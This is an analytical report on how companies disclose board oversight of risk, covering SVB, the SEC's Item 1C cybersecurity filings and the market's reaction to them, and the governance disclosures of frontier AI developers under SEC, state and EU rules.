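Readers later disagreed about why SVB's Risk Committee had met more often. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) quotes an expert who inferred that "there was panic." Internal Auditor's *The Missed Risks* took the increase as a sign that "the board was doing something," and Banking Dive suggested that the committee might have been making up for the missing officer. The proxy statement also supports a more routine explanation, that the board abolished its Credit Committee in April 2022 and gave the Risk Committee more to do. Together, the two committees met 15 times in 2021 and 20 times in 2022, a much smaller increase than the Risk Committee's alone.

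The newsletter writer nongaap argued in *SIVB* that the meetings, the vacancy and a change of committee chair together were strong evidence that insiders knew of a serious problem. The inference is reasonable, but nongaap drew it after the collapse. A shareholder who spotted the same facts in early March 2023 would have had good reason to question the directors, but only a few days to do so before the bank closed. The vote on the directors was not due until April 27, almost seven weeks after the closure. The bank's accounts had contained an earlier and clearer warning. By a calculation that nongaap quotes, unrealized losses on one group of bonds had reached $15.9 billion by the end of September 2022, more than the $11.8 billion of shareholders' capital available to absorb them.

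## What companies have written under the 2023 cybersecurity rule, and how investors reacted

The first Item 1C sections appeared in annual reports filed in early 2024. They are easier to study than the risk oversight paragraphs in proxy statements because each has its own heading and thousands of companies published one within a few months. Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, analyzed 3,440 of them, excluding shell companies, funds and very small businesses. They measured the text, examined why it differed between companies, and tested whether investors responded.

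### What the first filings contained

The median cybersecurity section was 710 words long, and half of the companies wrote between 516 and 925 words. Companies with a market value above $10 billion averaged about 900 words, and those below $10 million about 500. Financial companies and utilities wrote the most. Health care companies wrote a moderate amount, although they hold patients' records.

To estimate how much of each section was padding, the researchers had a language model summarize it and measured how much shorter the summary was. The average reduction was 59 percent, so a section of average length would shrink from 739 words to about 300. In an earlier study, the same method gave a 79 percent reduction for the part of the 10-K where managers explain the year's results. By this measure Item 1C is less padded, but the method counts everything the model leaves out as padding, including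 details that a careful reader might want.

About 5 percent of the words, or roughly 35 in a typical section, were specific details such as names, numbers and dates. The specificity score overstates how much some of these details reveal. For example, it counts the abbreviation CISO as specific, although most large companies have a chief information security officer. Large companies' sections scored higher on both padding and specificity, so a long section usually contains more filler as well as more facts.

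Companies could have met the rule by moving text from their risk factors into the new section. To check whether they did, the researchers trained a program to sort cybersecurity sentences into eight topics based on Item 106, and applied it to both sections of the 10-K. The table combines three minor topics.

| Topic | Risk factors, 2023 | Risk factors, 2024 | Item 1C, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that attacks have done or could do | 75.7% | 76.1% | 13.3% |
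| Processes for handling the risk | 16.3% | 16.2% | 42.6% |
| Board oversight | 1.1% | 1.0% | 20.4% |
| Managers' role | 1.0% | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| Overseeing suppliers' security | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Median number of sentences on cybersecurity | 25 | 26 | 29 |

Companies left their risk factors almost unchanged and added 29 sentences, mostly on other topics. About six of those sentences concerned the board, whereas the 2023 risk factors had about one sentence on the board for every four companies.

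The comparison covers only the 10-K, though. Many large companies, including almost all of the Fortune 100 by 2022, had already described in their proxy statements how their boards oversee cybersecurity. For them, Item 1C may have repeated information investors could already find in the proxy statement. It probably added the most at smaller companies that had written little about cybersecurity oversight before.

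### What explains the differences between companies

Company characteristics explained only 16 to 18 percent of the variation in the sections' length, padding and specificity. Larger and more profitable companies wrote longer and more specific sections, as did companies with a board risk committee. Companies' sections also resembled those of their closest competitors, which is consistent with drafters copying one another. Companies with more institutional shareholders wrote longer and more padded sections but not more specific ones, so pressure from large investors may have added text without adding facts.

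Companies whose previous annual report contained more legal language, a rough sign of exposure to lawsuits, wrote shorter and less specific sections. This supports the lawyers' explanation for boilerplate. Haapamäki and Sihvonen add that companies may be vague to avoid helping attackers.

The researchers' most awkward finding for the rule's supporters is that companies that had previously disclosed an attack did not write longer or more specific sections than other companies. About 16 percent of the companies had disclosed one, and the comparison allows for size and other differences. Known weaknesses in a company's computer controls made no difference either. Technology companies wrote about 11 percent more words, but their text was no more specific.

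Before the rule, a past breach was one of the strongest predictors of how much a company disclosed about cybersecurity. The researchers think the mandate created a common minimum, which removed the extra reason breached companies had to write more. An investor therefore can't tell from the length or specificity of Item 1C whether a company has a history of attacks. But these measures don't capture meaning, and one short sentence about a past attack could tell investors a great deal.

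The researchers also interviewed four experts: the research chief of a listed cybersecurity company, a director of another, the head of an industry association, and a chief financial officer who sits on an audit committee. All four read sample sections and thought companies had written them mainly to comply with the rule, because of fear of lawsuits and the sensitivity of the information. One worried that large companies' detailed reports give a misleading picture of the average company's security. The experts thought the rule mainly helped companies internally, through clearer documentation and accountability to the board. The sample was small, and none of the four spoke as an investor.

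### How the largest companies describe their boards

Gibson Dunn's *Cybersecurity Overview* (2024) looks more closely at the part of Item 1C on boards, using 97 companies in the S&P 100. Their sections averaged 980 words and ranged from 368 to 2,023. A committee had the main responsibility for overseeing cybersecurity at 66 percent of the companies, a committee and the full board shared it at 28 percent, and the full board kept it at 6 percent. Where a committee was involved, it was the audit committee at 78 percent of companies and a risk committee at 19 percent.

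Every company disclosed that managers report to the board or the responsible committee, and 82 percent described the reports as regular, so most of the largest companies publish something close to the invented "regular reports" sentence in the earlier example. The answers were nearly as uniform on the topics that the SEC suggested in paragraph (b), which the American Bar Association's committee had complained about. Almost all the companies (98 percent) disclosed that they use outside assessors or consultants, usually without naming them, and all described some process for checking suppliers. Fewer companies (61 percent) described a set process for bringing certain incidents to the board. Item 106 does not explicitly ask about such a process for the board, so these answers may reveal slightly more.

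Companies were also cautious about saying whether cyber threats had materially affected them or were reasonably likely to. Forty percent reported no such effect, in wording close to the rule's, and more than half of those added a qualifier such as "not aware" or "do not believe." Another 22 percent did not answer in Item 1C, though most of them referred readers to their risk factors.

Only 14 percent mentioned directors with experience in information security, a disclosure that the SEC had proposed requiring and then dropped. Gibson Dunn suggests that some companies included it because the proxy adviser ISS asks about such directors when it scores companies' governance. The figure understates how many companies disclose this experience, because they usually describe directors' backgrounds in the proxy statement.

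The SEC's staff did little to press companies for more disclosure. By the end of November 2024 it had sent five letters about Item 1C, none of them to these 97 companies. In two of the letters, the staff asked companies to add a section they had left out. In another, it asked a company to describe what its executives and board were each responsible for, and the company agreed to do so in future.

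### Whether the text changed after the first year

The accounting firm EY counts what Fortune 100 companies disclose about cybersecurity in their proxy statements and 10-Ks combined. Its *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) covers the 80 companies that had filed both by the end of July 2025. The 2023 figures predate Item 1C.

| Share of companies disclosing | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
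| A manager who briefs the board on cybersecurity | 27% | 32% | 56% | 89% |
| How often managers report, in any terms | 44% | 56% | 77% | 99% |
| Reports at least once a year or once a quarter | 18% | 34% | 49% | 60% |
| Use of an independent outside adviser | 14% | 23% | 43% | 99% |
| Alignment with an outside security standard | 4% | 11% | 30% | 73% |
| Oversight by the audit committee | 62% | 68% | 77% | 78% |
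| Cybersecurity expertise that a director has or the board seeks | 53% | 70% | 78% | 86% |

The share of companies disclosing that they use outside advisers, a topic Item 106 suggests they address, rose from 43 to 99 percent. Some companies may have hired advisers because of the rule, but many probably already had them without mentioning them. The share stating a specific reporting interval rose by only 11 percentage points after the rule, less than in either of the previous two-year periods. The SEC had dropped its proposal to require companies to state the interval. Most of the largest companies now do so voluntarily, while the rest use words such as "regularly" or "periodically."

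The clearest change between the first and second years under the rule was in references to outside security standards, such as the framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The share of companies claiming to follow one rose from 57 to 73 percent, although the rule does not mention standards. Companies word these claims loosely. Gibson Dunn found companies saying that their programs "leveraged" the NIST framework, were "informed by" it or were "based on" it, none of which commits a company to following all of its recommendations.

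Companies' descriptions of their boards hardly changed. EY (2024) found that the audit committee oversaw cybersecurity at 81 percent of the Fortune 100, and a year later the figure was 78 percent. The share of companies looking for directors with cybersecurity expertise went from 72 to 73 percent.

A larger comparison, Derek Dye's *Cybersecurity trends in SEC filings* (CSO Online, 2026), also found little change between 2024 and 2025 in the Item 1C sections of 200 large companies. The number of companies giving a chief information security officer the main responsibility rose from 137 to 142, and the number citing NIST's framework rose from 113 to 118. Audit committees, including those with combined names such as "audit and risk," oversaw cybersecurity at about 138 companies, and that number changed little.

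Dye used two language models to extract the answers and had one of them settle disagreements. This step changed 10 to 30 percent of the entries, depending on the question, so a difference of five companies is smaller than the likely error. Dye called the passages on security testing and practice drills mostly boilerplate. More than 50 of the 200 companies did not make clear who their head of security reports to. This matters because a security chief who reports to the head of technology may find it hard to criticize the technology. A reader who studied a company's first section probably learned little more from the second.

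### The market test

Annual reports contain a lot of news, so it is hard to isolate investors' reaction to one section. Haapamäki and Sihvonen excluded companies that announced earnings around the time they filed and companies whose shares cost $1 or less, which left 1,204 filings. For each filing, they measured the share's return from the day before to the day after and subtracted the market's return. They ignored whether the result was positive or negative, because a section could contain good or bad news. They also compared trading volume over those three days with its normal level.

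The researchers detected no relationship between a section's length, padding or specificity and either the size of the price move or trading volume. They also found none when they looked separately at companies that had suffered attacks, at industries with high cyber risk, and at the 32 companies that had reported a cyberattack on Form 8-K in the previous year. Comparing each section with what a company of that size and type would normally write gave the same result.

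Analysts showed no more interest than traders. The researchers scored how prominent cybersecurity was when analysts questioned managers on earnings calls. They compared US companies with foreign companies outside the rule, before and after it took effect, using 345 companies that had discussed the subject at least once. Cybersecurity became slightly more prominent on the US companies' calls, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

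Their last test came closest to isolating interest in Item 1C. In 2024 some companies had to amend their annual reports because they had left that section out. These amendments contain no new financial results, so people who download them are probably interested in cybersecurity. They drew an estimated 25 percent or so more views than would be expected based on other amendments. But only 11 of the 760 amendments in the sample added a missing Item 1C, far too few to tell a real increase from chance.

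### What the missing reaction means

The price test compares filings with one another, and all 1,204 contained an Item 1C. It can show whether investors reacted more strongly to longer or more specific sections, but not whether prices would have been different without the rule. If every section had given investors a small amount of useful information, regardless of its length, the test would not have detected it.

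A rough calculation from the published figures also suggests that the test could have missed a modest effect but not a large one. Suppose one company's section has seven specific details per hundred words and another's has five, a typical difference. The data are compatible with the first company's three-day price move being anywhere from about 0.34 percentage points smaller to 0.25 points larger than the second's. At a company worth $1 billion, a quarter of a percentage point is $2.5 million.

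One would expect modest effects. If an investor learned from Item 1C that a company's yearly chance of a serious attack was 2 percent instead of 4 percent, and such an attack would cost 3 percent of the company's value, the expected loss would fall by 0.06 percent of the share price per year. Even if the investor expected the difference to last ten years, it would be worth at most about 0.6 percent. The test would detect that only if specific text reliably contained such news, but in practice some specific sections would reassure investors, some would worry them and many would do neither.

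Haapamäki and Sihvonen offer another explanation, drawn from a 1998 theory by Frank Gigler and Thomas Hemmer. In that theory, annual reports mostly confirm what companies have already disclosed in more timely ways. Prices do not move when the annual report appears, but managers are honest in the earlier disclosures because they know the report will expose exaggerations. If investors learn of material attacks from Form 8-K, a quiet reaction to Item 1C could mean that the system works.

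This explanation fits the part of Item 1C on material attacks better than the part on the board. Only 32 of the 1,204 companies had filed an incident report in the previous year, and such reports cover attacks but not who supervises security. Investors who already knew about the board's role more likely learned of it from the proxy statement. The researchers accept that their result is equally consistent with investors finding Item 1C uninformative.

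A test based on share prices also does not capture some of the ways investors said they would use the disclosure. For example, a pension fund may look up the responsible committee before voting on its members without ever trading a share. Still, the SEC predicted that the rule would make share prices more accurate, and the first year of filings offers little support for that prediction. Investors may learn to read the sections better once they have several years of them to compare.

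### How investors react to reports of attacks

Investors do react to news of actual cyberattacks. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers all 54 reports that 36 companies filed under the new Form 8-K requirement by November 12, 2025. From the day before the report to five trading days after it, the companies' shares fell 3.07 percent on average. A drop that large would be unlikely if the reports had no effect.

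Small companies accounted for the whole decline. Shares of companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49 percent on average, while shares of larger companies rose 0.43 percent. A large company can usually absorb the cost of an attack that would threaten a small one.

These figures are rougher than those from the Item 1C test. Block did not subtract the market's movement, so some of the changes may reflect general rises and falls in share prices. Fifteen companies filed more than one report, and some of the later reports may have been updates on the same attack. But older research is consistent with the figures. A 2016 review by Georgios Spanos and Lefteris Angelis, which Haapamäki and Sihvonen summarize, covered 45 studies of security breach announcements and found a significant fall in the share price in about three-quarters of the cases. Theft of confidential data hurt share prices, while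 attacks that defaced a website or temporarily blocked access to it usually did not.

Gordon and colleagues (2024), also summarized there, found that share prices fell more sharply when companies disclosed a breach on Form 8-K than when the news came out another way, and then recovered more strongly. Investors may have taken the choice of Form 8-K as a sign that the company considered the breach serious. The difference in price reactions may shrink under the 2023 rule, which gives companies less freedom over where to disclose a breach.

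AT&T's 2024 filings show how the two kinds of disclosure differ. In Item 1C of its February annual report, the company said that its board had delegated oversight of data security to the audit committee and that a chief information security officer led a large team. In July it reported on Form 8-K that in April intruders had copied records of customers' calls and texts from a workspace on another company's cloud platform. Shareholders could learn about the breach from the 8-K and see from Item 1C which committee to question.

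The contrast makes the quiet response to Item 1C less surprising. If a material attack barely moves the share price of a company worth more than $2 billion, a description of the committee that oversees such attacks is unlikely to move it. The reaction to incident reports also shows that investors, at least in small companies, care about cybersecurity.

### Whether fuller text goes with better security

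Security measures appear to help. Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, cite a survey of Israeli companies in which those with more protections had fewer incidents. It is harder to tell whether outsiders can identify well-protected companies from what they publish.

Li, No and Wang (2018) studied what companies wrote about cybersecurity in their risk factors before and after the SEC staff's 2011 guidance. According to Haapamäki and Sihvonen's summary of the study, few companies mentioned cybersecurity before the guidance, and those that did were more likely to suffer a breach later. After the guidance, many more companies mentioned it, and the link with later breaches weakened.

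An invented example shows how this can happen without any company lying. Of 1,000 companies, 65 will be breached. At first only 100 companies mention cyber risk, and 20 of them are breached, compared with 45 of the 900 that don't. Companies that mention the risk are four times as likely to be breached (20 percent against 5 percent). Then the regulator encourages every company to mention it, and 800 do. Of these, 56 are breached, compared with 9 of the other 200 (7 percent against 4.5 percent). The companies are as secure as before, but readers can now tell much less about which ones are likely to be breached from whether they mention the risk.

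In that study, companies that wrote more about cyber risk tended to have more breaches, because companies in greater danger had more to disclose. One might expect the opposite for Item 1C, which is mainly about protection. But every company has to publish an Item 1C section, so investors can learn only from differences in what the sections contain.

Adams and Moore identified 61 listed companies that criminals had attacked between 2018 and 2021 with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They then sorted 7,681 statements from 314 of the companies' annual reports into four categories: risks the company might face, damage it had suffered, its response to attacks, and its measures to reduce the risk.

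Before the attacks, only 18 percent of the companies had mentioned ransomware as a risk. Warnings about particular kinds of harm, such as legal costs or business interruptions, were common but predicted little. Companies that had warned of a harm later reported suffering it about 57 percent of the time, compared with about 47 percent for companies that had not, and the difference was not statistically significant.

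They also asked whether companies that had described protective measures before the attack suffered less. Of the 47 companies that reported no specific financial loss, 26 (55 percent) had described such measures, compared with four of the 14 (29 percent) that reported one. This is the result most favorable to disclosure, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time. Companies that called their attack immaterial were hardly more likely than the rest to have described protective measures before it.

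Reported losses are also a poor measure of real ones. Nine of the 14 companies that gave a figure also discussed insurance payouts or coverage for the attack, compared with seven of the other 47. An insurer needs to know what an attack cost before it pays, so companies that make a claim are more likely to have a number to publish. Some of the companies that gave no figure may never have calculated one.

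The furniture maker Steelcase had not mentioned cybersecurity in its annual reports before its attack. The attack forced a temporary worldwide shutdown that delayed about $60 million of revenue, but the company told investors the effect was not material. Sinclair, a television company, estimated that it lost about $63 million in advertising revenue from its attack, and its board then set up a cybersecurity subcommittee. A reader who later found that subcommittee in Sinclair's filings might take it as a sign of a careful board, although it was a response to a costly failure.

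All 61 companies had been attacked, so the study can't show whether the text would have helped anyone predict which companies would be. Adams and Moore left Item 1C out of their main analysis because it was too new, but they did count its statements about protective measures. Among companies that had to include Item 1C in their 2023 reports, the median number of these statements was 19 with the section counted. Across the whole sample, the median without it was one. Investors now have far more of the kind of text that looked most promising, but nobody has yet tested whether it predicts attacks or losses.

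Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022), in *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*, matched 279 annual reports that followed a data breach with reports from similar companies that had not been breached. Breached companies expanded their cybersecurity risk factors more than their matches did, but only after severe breaches, which suggests that managers were telling investors about a real change in risk. Companies that expanded the text also seemed somewhat less likely to suffer another breach. The researchers suspect that disclosure may deter attackers, but these companies may instead have fixed more of their security problems.

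A breached company's shares fell if it cut its risk factors in the next annual report, however severe the breach had been, but did not react if it expanded them. Routine text can therefore matter to investors when they have a reason to expect a change. A similar test of Item 1C would look at companies that suffer an attack and then publish a shorter or vaguer section, or leave their description of the board unchanged.

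### Cheaper capital for companies that disclosed their spending

The strongest evidence that companies benefit financially from disclosure predates Item 1C. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* covers 1,933 US companies outside finance and real estate from 2006 to 2018. About 42 percent disclosed at least once that they had invested in cybersecurity. The researchers estimated that this disclosure lowered a company's cost of capital by 7.6 percent, which would reduce an average cost of 8.5 percent a year to about 7.9 percent. The estimate was about a fifth smaller when they allowed for other differences between companies.

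Companies that disclose their spending may be better run, and so able to raise money more cheaply anyway. To account for this, the researchers used the letters that SEC staff send to companies about their filings. A letter gives a company a reason to disclose more, but investors don't learn of the letter until the review is over. If the company's cost of capital falls before then, the extra disclosure is a likely cause. The letters could also prompt other improvements in the annual report, so the researchers adjusted for the report's general quality. They also repeated the analysis using attacks on other companies in the same industry, instead of letters, as the prompt for disclosure.

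The reduction in the cost of capital was larger when a company's text differed more from its competitors' text. This is the closest available evidence that companies lose something by using boilerplate. The result was only marginally significant for the overall cost of capital, but stronger for the costs of equity and debt separately. The reduction was also larger at companies that had more analysts following them, had more institutional shareholders, or used more kinds of security software. Companies that invested in such software without disclosing it got no significant benefit. The researchers think that a brief mention prompts analysts to investigate, and that the cost of capital falls when they find real spending behind it.

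The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with the SEC's 2023 reasoning that a cyberattack usually hits one company and so should not change the return investors demand. The researchers calculated the cost of equity with a standard formula, which takes the return on safe government bonds and adds a premium based on how strongly the company's shares move with the whole market. A risk that affects only one company does not change the result. Either investors treat cyber risk as partly a market-wide danger, or the disclosure coincided with other changes that made the shares less sensitive to the market.

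The study also measured voluntary disclosures about security spending, which differ from what Item 106 requires and which paragraph (c), on the board, does not cover. Mentioning such investments sets a company apart when fewer than half of companies do so, but a sentence about security measures that nearly every company has to write cannot. The finding on distinctive text suggests that companies would gain the most by going beyond the standard answers.

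## What frontier AI companies must already disclose about board oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which in late 2026 include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Neither of the SEC's rules on board oversight mentions AI, so a listed company that builds frontier models could comply with both without mentioning its models. Some developers disclose more. California, New York and the European Union also have their own rules, which apply whether or not a developer is publicly listed.

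### Which developers the SEC's rules reach

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years and make both disclosures annually. Two more developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised about $75 billion in June, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed in November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The SEC declared its registration statement effective on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Ortutay.

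| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Item 106 (annual report) | Item 407(h) (proxy statement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Listed for years | Every year | Every year |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Listed since June 2026 | First due in early 2027 | First due with its first annual meeting |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | First due in early 2027 | First due with its first annual meeting |
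| OpenAI | Private | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The dates for the new companies assume that their fiscal years end in December. Nasdaq lets a newly listed company hold its first annual meeting up to a year after the end of its first fiscal year on the exchange, so the first Item 407(h) descriptions from SpaceX and Anthropic could come as late as December 2027.

People who bought shares in the two offerings therefore had no right to either description, but they did have the registration statement. Anthropic submitted a draft to the SEC on June 1 but did not have to publish it then (Anthropic, 2026). The public version appeared on October 26, 23 days before the company set its share price.

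### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual way of choosing directors. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board, which is four of seven directors according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.

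The trust's appointees have not always held a board majority in practice. Anthropic announced that they became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined the board. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October. The trust's directors then held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

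The same post noted that the agreement governing the trust was not public. Nineteen days later, Anthropic filed it with the SEC as part of its registration. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, outside shareholders can enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Even if voting shares made up only half of the company's $1.5 trillion value, such a stake would cost about $75 billion. The company, the founders and the trustees who vote on the trust's behalf can also enforce the agreement, but a shareholder might want to challenge the conduct of any of them.

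Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the filing, the committee's members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is the lead independent director. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance requirements. Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

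Amodei also chairs the board, and her brother Dario is chief executive. Because different people hold the two posts, Item 407(h) will not require Anthropic to describe Hastings's duties in its first proxy statement.

According to Sharma's summary of the filing, a team of employees analyzes whether each model could help cyberattackers before its release, and the company may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. The board committee "helps oversee" safety and security, in Sharma's paraphrase. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate giving the board the final decision on a release.

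Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published separately, is more specific. Under it, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments and release plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies' AI already creates. Sharma calls these safeguards substantive but asks what would happen if managers, the board and the trust disagreed.

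Most AI companies with a safety committee could truthfully write that it helps oversee safety, so readers learn little from the phrase. The approval rule is more informative because it specifies a situation in which the directors must act, and a shareholder could ask whether that situation has arisen and how they voted. But Anthropic wrote the policy and can amend it.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the registration statement more skeptically. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. He also thought the company played down the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business. Much of the criticism concerns tone, but the point about overruling the trust bears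 directly on oversight, and a summary that mentions only the trust's power to choose most directors would omit it.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended registration statement, discloses that Musk, the chief executive, can elect the board that supervises him. He can elect a majority of the directors as long as he holds most of the votes attached to one class of shares, and the rest as long as he holds most of the votes overall. As a controlled company, SpaceX also planned to use the exemptions from Nasdaq's governance requirements.

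The Council of Institutional Investors (CII) objected in a letter on June 9. The council wants unequal voting rights to end within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them (CII, 2026). SpaceX set no end date, and Musk's shares lose their extra votes only if he transfers them.

Investors also complained about what SpaceX did not disclose about xAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, SOC Investment Group pointed out that the filing did not mention a post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. The Jerusalem Post reported that SpaceX did warn it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's products. Because this warning was a risk factor, SpaceX had to describe the threat to its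 business but not what its directors were doing about it.

OpenAI has no SEC filings, but the public knows that its directors have an unusually explicit power over releases. In October 2025 the company reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of it and appoints and removes all its directors. California's attorney general reviewed the change and signed a memorandum with OpenAI that sets out the authority of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Fortune (2026) describes this power as a veto.

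Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of employees assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone acting in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, so the committee does not make the ordinary decisions.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the business's board as a non-voting observer. Aprill also said that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. The memorandum shows that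 the committee may stop a release, but outsiders would need different records to learn whether it has ever come close to doing so.

The attorney general obtained this commitment while reviewing a charity's assets. Neither of the SEC's rules would have produced it.

### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

The older listed companies assign AI oversight to committees with broader duties. Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement lists responsible AI among the duties of the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, along with subjects such as privacy and competition law. Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee and Meta's Audit & Risk Oversight Committee have the main responsibility for risk.

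These companies' safety policies mostly cover decisions made by managers. Under the February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, internal councils approve the response when a model nears a dangerous capability. The councils consist of Google and Google DeepMind staff, not Alphabet directors. Readers can therefore learn more about who can stop a Google model from the framework than from Alphabet's proxy statement. The company does not have to explain in either document when the decision would go to the board.

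### How many companies describe board oversight of AI

Few listed companies build frontier models, but many now mention AI as a risk. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning." They checked a random sample of 385 matches by hand, and only two were not about AI.

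| Fiscal year | Companies mentioning AI in the 10-K | Average number of AI sentences, where there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 17% | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 19% | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 35% | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 51% | 9.3 |

The share mentioning AI in the risk factors rose faster, from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. Twenty-six percent of all companies mentioned AI in the risk factors but not in the description of their business. Some of them may face real dangers from other people's AI, such as more effective fraud. Others may have added the warning because competitors did.

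The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed US technology firms. Companies mostly wrote about legal and competitive risks. A growing number mentioned wider harms such as cyberattacks and fraud, but many entries were generic or did not describe what the company was doing to reduce the risk. By late 2024 the SEC's staff was asking companies to define what they meant by AI, describe risks specific to themselves and back up their claims about the technology.

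The study contains little information about boards. The risk factors and business sections accounted for 91 percent of the mentions of AI, and the study did not cover proxy statements. EY's 2025 review of the Fortune 100 did cover them. It found that 48 percent of companies mentioned AI when describing how the board oversees risk, up from 16 percent a year earlier, and that 40 percent had made at least one board committee responsible for AI, up from 11 percent.

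New committees alone are unlikely to explain such fast growth. An audit committee that already oversaw technology could quickly add "including artificial intelligence" to its charter. Some boards surely did begin to discuss AI seriously that year, but the counts don't distinguish them from boards that only changed the wording.

### The Investor Advisory Committee's recommendation

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which had supported most of the 2022 cybersecurity proposal, recommended that the SEC issue guidance asking companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose how the board oversees its use, if it does, and report AI's material effects on their internal operations and customers. According to a figure the committee cited, 15 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about board oversight of AI. EY's figure is much higher, probably in part because EY looked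 at the Fortune 100, which are larger companies, and counted passing mentions.

The recommendation would treat AI much as Item 106 treats cybersecurity, though in less detail. It applies to companies that use AI, so a bank with a customer service chatbot would give the same sort of answer as a developer of frontier models. A company could describe how its board oversees "the deployment of AI" without covering dangerous capabilities, security around unreleased models or who can delay a launch.

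Atkins was unenthusiastic about the committee's idea. At the meeting, he warned against writing detailed requirements for each new development that affects business, and argued that the existing principles-based rules already cover material effects of AI. The changes to Regulation S-K that the SEC proposed in May and November 2026 do not include the idea. The two recent arguments for cutting Item 106 are that it singles out one risk and that it pressures companies to change how they govern themselves. Both would apply equally to an AI version.

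### Duties under state and European law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework on their websites describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

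The framework must cover ten topics, including the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out the rest. A developer can address this topic by naming a committee of managers, without mentioning its directors. California also requires a large developer to let employees report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The public does not see the reports or responses. But a director who receives a warning this way could not easily tell a court later that nobody had raised the problem, which might matter in a *Caremark* suit like those over Blue Bell and Boeing.

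The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer's lawyers therefore have the same reason as lawyers in securities cases to prefer vague wording, but a framework that omits a required topic also breaks the law.

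New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with changes that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a similar framework, including their internal governance practices, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. Like California's law, the act does not specifically require a description of the board.

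The European Union comes closest to regulating the board itself. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers them a way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

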